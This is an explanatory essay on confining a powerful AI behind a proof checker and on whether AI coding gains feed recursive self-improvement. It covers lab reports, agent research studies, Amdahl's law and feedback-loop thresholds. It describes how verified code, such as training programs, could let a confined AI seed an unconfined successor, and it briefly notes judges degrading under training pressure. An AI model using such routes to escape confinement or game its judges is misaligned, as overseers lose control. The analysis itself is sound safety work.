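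An output that is easy to check can still be harmful. Proving that a program has no security weakness is hard, but once someone has found one, a machine can confirm within seconds that the attack works. A way into a bank's computers is therefore a checkable output, and so is the key to someone's encrypted messages. The box that supplies answers bit by bit would supply these too if asked. Whoever chooses the questions has to rule out such requests, because a proof checker cannot decide which requests to allow.

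Code raises one more problem because a running program can send messages, move money or open valves, whereas a proof in number theory changes nothing until a person reads it. Engineers can often prove that a program meets its specification and resists outside attacks, but proving that it does no damage elsewhere is far harder. For example, a program might send only ordinary, permitted requests to other computers, and one sequence of them could trigger an unknown fault in an old database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program could reach, including faults that nobody has discovered.

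People can reduce the problem by limiting what the program can access. A verified compression library does not need the internet, and a firewall only needs to pass or block incoming traffic. The guarantee is most convincing for components like these, whose inputs and outputs a specification can list completely, and least convincing for programs meant to produce something new and powerful. For example, code that trains another AI model could meet its full specification and still produce an unconfined model.

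## How gains in coding feed into AI research

Developers build language models with software. Programs gather the text for pre-training, carry out training algorithms such as GRPO, check the model's attempts and run the benchmarks that compare models. An AI that only writes programs can therefore help build a stronger AI, which isn't true of an AI that only proves theorems about prime numbers.

### A theorem and a training program

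Suppose a confined AI submits two pieces of work that both pass a proof checker. One is a theorem about prime numbers. The other is a program that trains a language model, with a proof that the program computes every update exactly as the formula prescribes and never contacts another computer.

Running the program produces a new AI model, whereas reading the theorem only shows that a statement is true. The proof covers the arithmetic of the training, but the new model's abilities depend on the data, the rewards and the amount of compute, and nobody knows how to write a full specification for those abilities. The new model has not gone through the gate's checks, and it may have abilities that the confined AI lacks.

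Mathematics can help AI research too. A theorem might show how to multiply large tables of numbers in fewer steps, and this multiplication is most of the computation in training a model. But the new method speeds up training only after someone turns it into a program, which the AI can do itself if it is allowed to write code.

### Which research tasks are cheap to check

Research also involves work other than programming. The ratings below are rough judgements about typical projects.

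| Step | How to check it | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Wait to see whether the answer mattered | Very high, often months |
| Designing an experiment | Ask experts, or run it and see whether it settles the question | High |
| Writing and optimizing code | Run tests, time it, compare it with a slower version that people trust | Low for small models, high for full-scale training |
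| Running the experiment | Have a program watch for crashes and overspending | Low, though the run itself may be expensive |
| Interpreting the results | Repeat the experiment on other data or other models | Medium to high |

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt goes through the work of an AI company and asks which tasks an AI can check cheaply and complete without new ideas. He names four kinds:

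- writing a fast version of an experiment or model design from a precise description, since the AI can compare it on a small scale with a slow version that is known to work
- building straightforward internal tools
- testing prompts and the software around a model, where a good and cheap benchmark exists
- making some applications of AI run more efficiently.

He is unsure about two others, collecting data and building environments for reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell whether an environment is sound, and he doesn't know how much harm many flawed ones would do. Building environments matters for RLVR because an AI that could reliably write new tasks and their checkers would supply its successor's training material.

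Most research at AI companies fails at least one of his two conditions. Either the evaluation is expensive, or someone needs good judgement to find the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result. Even optimization becomes expensive to check at full scale, because some changes that speed up a large training run also alter what the model learns, and only another expensive run can show whether that does harm.

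The cost of checking also makes these skills hard to train. If each attempt at planning an experiment used $1,000 of computing, a run with as many attempts as R1-Zero's would cost $5.3 billion. Greenblatt thinks practice on smaller experiments might carry over to larger ones, which would avoid most of this expense. So far, though, he finds that AI models' judgement improves much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. When he tried to automate small safety-research projects, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. The AI made bad choices or mistook weak results for good ones.

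He expects AI that excels only at easily checked programming tasks to give companies a moderate speed-up before something else holds them back. Even so, the performance he saw on such tasks led him to raise his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

### What laboratories report about themselves

Most evidence of a speed-up comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

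In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, news articles reported that this had happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed those reports.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found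 that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. The increase reflects greater use of the models but doesn't measure how much research they complete, and the share may have been tiny at the start. OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical report on the models, doesn't mention this contribution.

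There is a little outside evidence. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. If the estimates are sound, AI was probably responsible, since no one can do that much unaided in a day. The study covers only programming by people who build a coding tool.

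### Research with a score and research without one

Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how slow the original code was, so these results don't imply the same gain in a real training run. But speed and correctness are both easy to check, and on this kind of task the model is now far ahead of people.

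Anthropic has also tried a more open task, finding ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

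Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research tasks that had no score. They obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data differs from its training data. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

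Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

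The agents failed where no program could correct them. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped with many that the experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

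Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. Laboratories have released stronger models since. The study also does not show how much progress at the frontier depends on questions like these. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

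Anthropic's own data show a similar contrast. When researchers had taken a wrong turn, its best model usually suggested a better next step than the one they took. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### Why ten times faster coding is not ten times faster research

If coding takes up half of a 100-day research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the coding takes 5 days instead of 50. The other work still takes 50 days, so the project takes 55 days and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 50 days and go only twice as fast.

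In computing this is known as Amdahl's law. If coding makes up a fraction $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

| Share of time spent on coding | Coding 10 times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Research may therefore speed up only modestly even when coding speeds up a lot. METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, far below the eightfold rise in code per engineer. This comparison can't test the formula, because the two figures cover different periods and Anthropic hasn't published how its researchers divide their time. Anthropic does report one bottleneck of the expected kind, since Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

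The limit assumes that only coding gets faster, but better code can also shorten the other steps. Suppose the remaining 50 days are 30 days of waiting for experiments and 20 of planning and interpretation. If coding is instant and optimized code halves the experiments' running time, the project takes 35 days and goes 2.9 times as fast. A program for reviewing code or a model that explains results well would cut the total further.

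Researchers can also change how they work when code takes almost no effort to write. A team can try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Greenblatt often made up for his agents' poor judgement by having them do a project far more thoroughly than a person would. He thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninspired research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up that progress a great deal.

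A reliable automatic judge of research would do the most to ease this limit. A laboratory could use it as the reward in training, and agents could use it to correct their own work. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts. But both final papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers can recognize good work or would reject any paper. A learned judge might also become less reliable as a model trains against it, as the rubric judges did in Scale AI's experiment.

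Computing power limits how far extra experiments can replace judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Researchers with ten times as many ideas would still have to test them on the same chips. Adding AI researchers may also bring smaller and smaller gains. Philip Trammell of Epoch AI points out that in standard models, every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, as though research could be divided into any number of parallel parts. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that agents will repeat one another's work and lose more effort to friction as their number grows.

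### When a speed-up would sustain itself

If AI doubles the speed of a laboratory's work, the laboratory will reach its next model sooner, and that model may help even more. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* expresses this as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics.

If this value is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. The 2026 paper adds that a laboratory could exceed 1 before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without exceeding it.

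Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate where the line is. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index and define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The loop has three links:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first link is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. Once efficiency has doubled, it therefore takes about twice the research effort to keep it growing at the same rate. The last link, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle link, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. It has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%, for those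 4.5 points to more than double research effort.

Almost no direct evidence exists for the middle link, so the team estimates it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI gave researchers no help at the time of the older model and made them four times as productive by the time of the newer one, the figure Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain per point is $4^{1/16} - 1$, or about 9%. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. The team concludes that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

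The margin is less secure than it looks. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, the first link is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below the 9%. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the rate would be 19% per point. By contrast, a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

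An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI probably gives the largest boost to improvements that are easy to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and a smaller one to new model designs. Some of the easily checked improvements can only go so far. If the routines that run on the chips already use half of the available capacity, optimization can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that stall when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck. They also find it plausible that progress would accelerate in software and mathematics while messier work improved slowly, which would widen the unevenness that RLVR has already helped to create.

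### What a rule that permits all code would allow

If a rule for confining a powerful AI allowed any code with a valid proof to leave, it would also allow out training programs, reinforcement-learning environments and the checkers inside them. A laboratory could keep its most powerful AI confined and use the approved code to train a successor outside confinement.

This can happen despite the bottlenecks, because people can do the work that the confined AI does badly. Staff choose the questions and interpret the results, while the AI writes the code and makes it fast. Anthropic describes its current division of labour similarly. By the bottleneck calculation, perfect code would at most double the speed of a laboratory that spends half its time on coding, if nothing else changed. The confined AI would therefore still accelerate AI development, but less than full automation would.

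The rule could instead exclude code for training or evaluating AI models. A training program is easy to recognize, but much of the code useful for AI research is more general. A faster routine for multiplying tables of numbers helps weather forecasters as well as AI companies, and a better compiler speeds up almost any program. Checking a proof about such code doesn't reveal how people will use it. A stricter rule might permit only components with a narrow and fully specified task, such as the verified firewall or the compression library. It would block most contributions to AI research, but also much of the software that makes a powerful programming AI valuable.

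Governments or companies could also control what runs on large groups of chips, a safeguard that doesn't depend on working out a program's purpose from its code. It would be difficult to enforce across countries because, as Anthropic observes, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. More efficient training code would make enforcement even harder, since fewer chips would be needed to reach a given level of ability.
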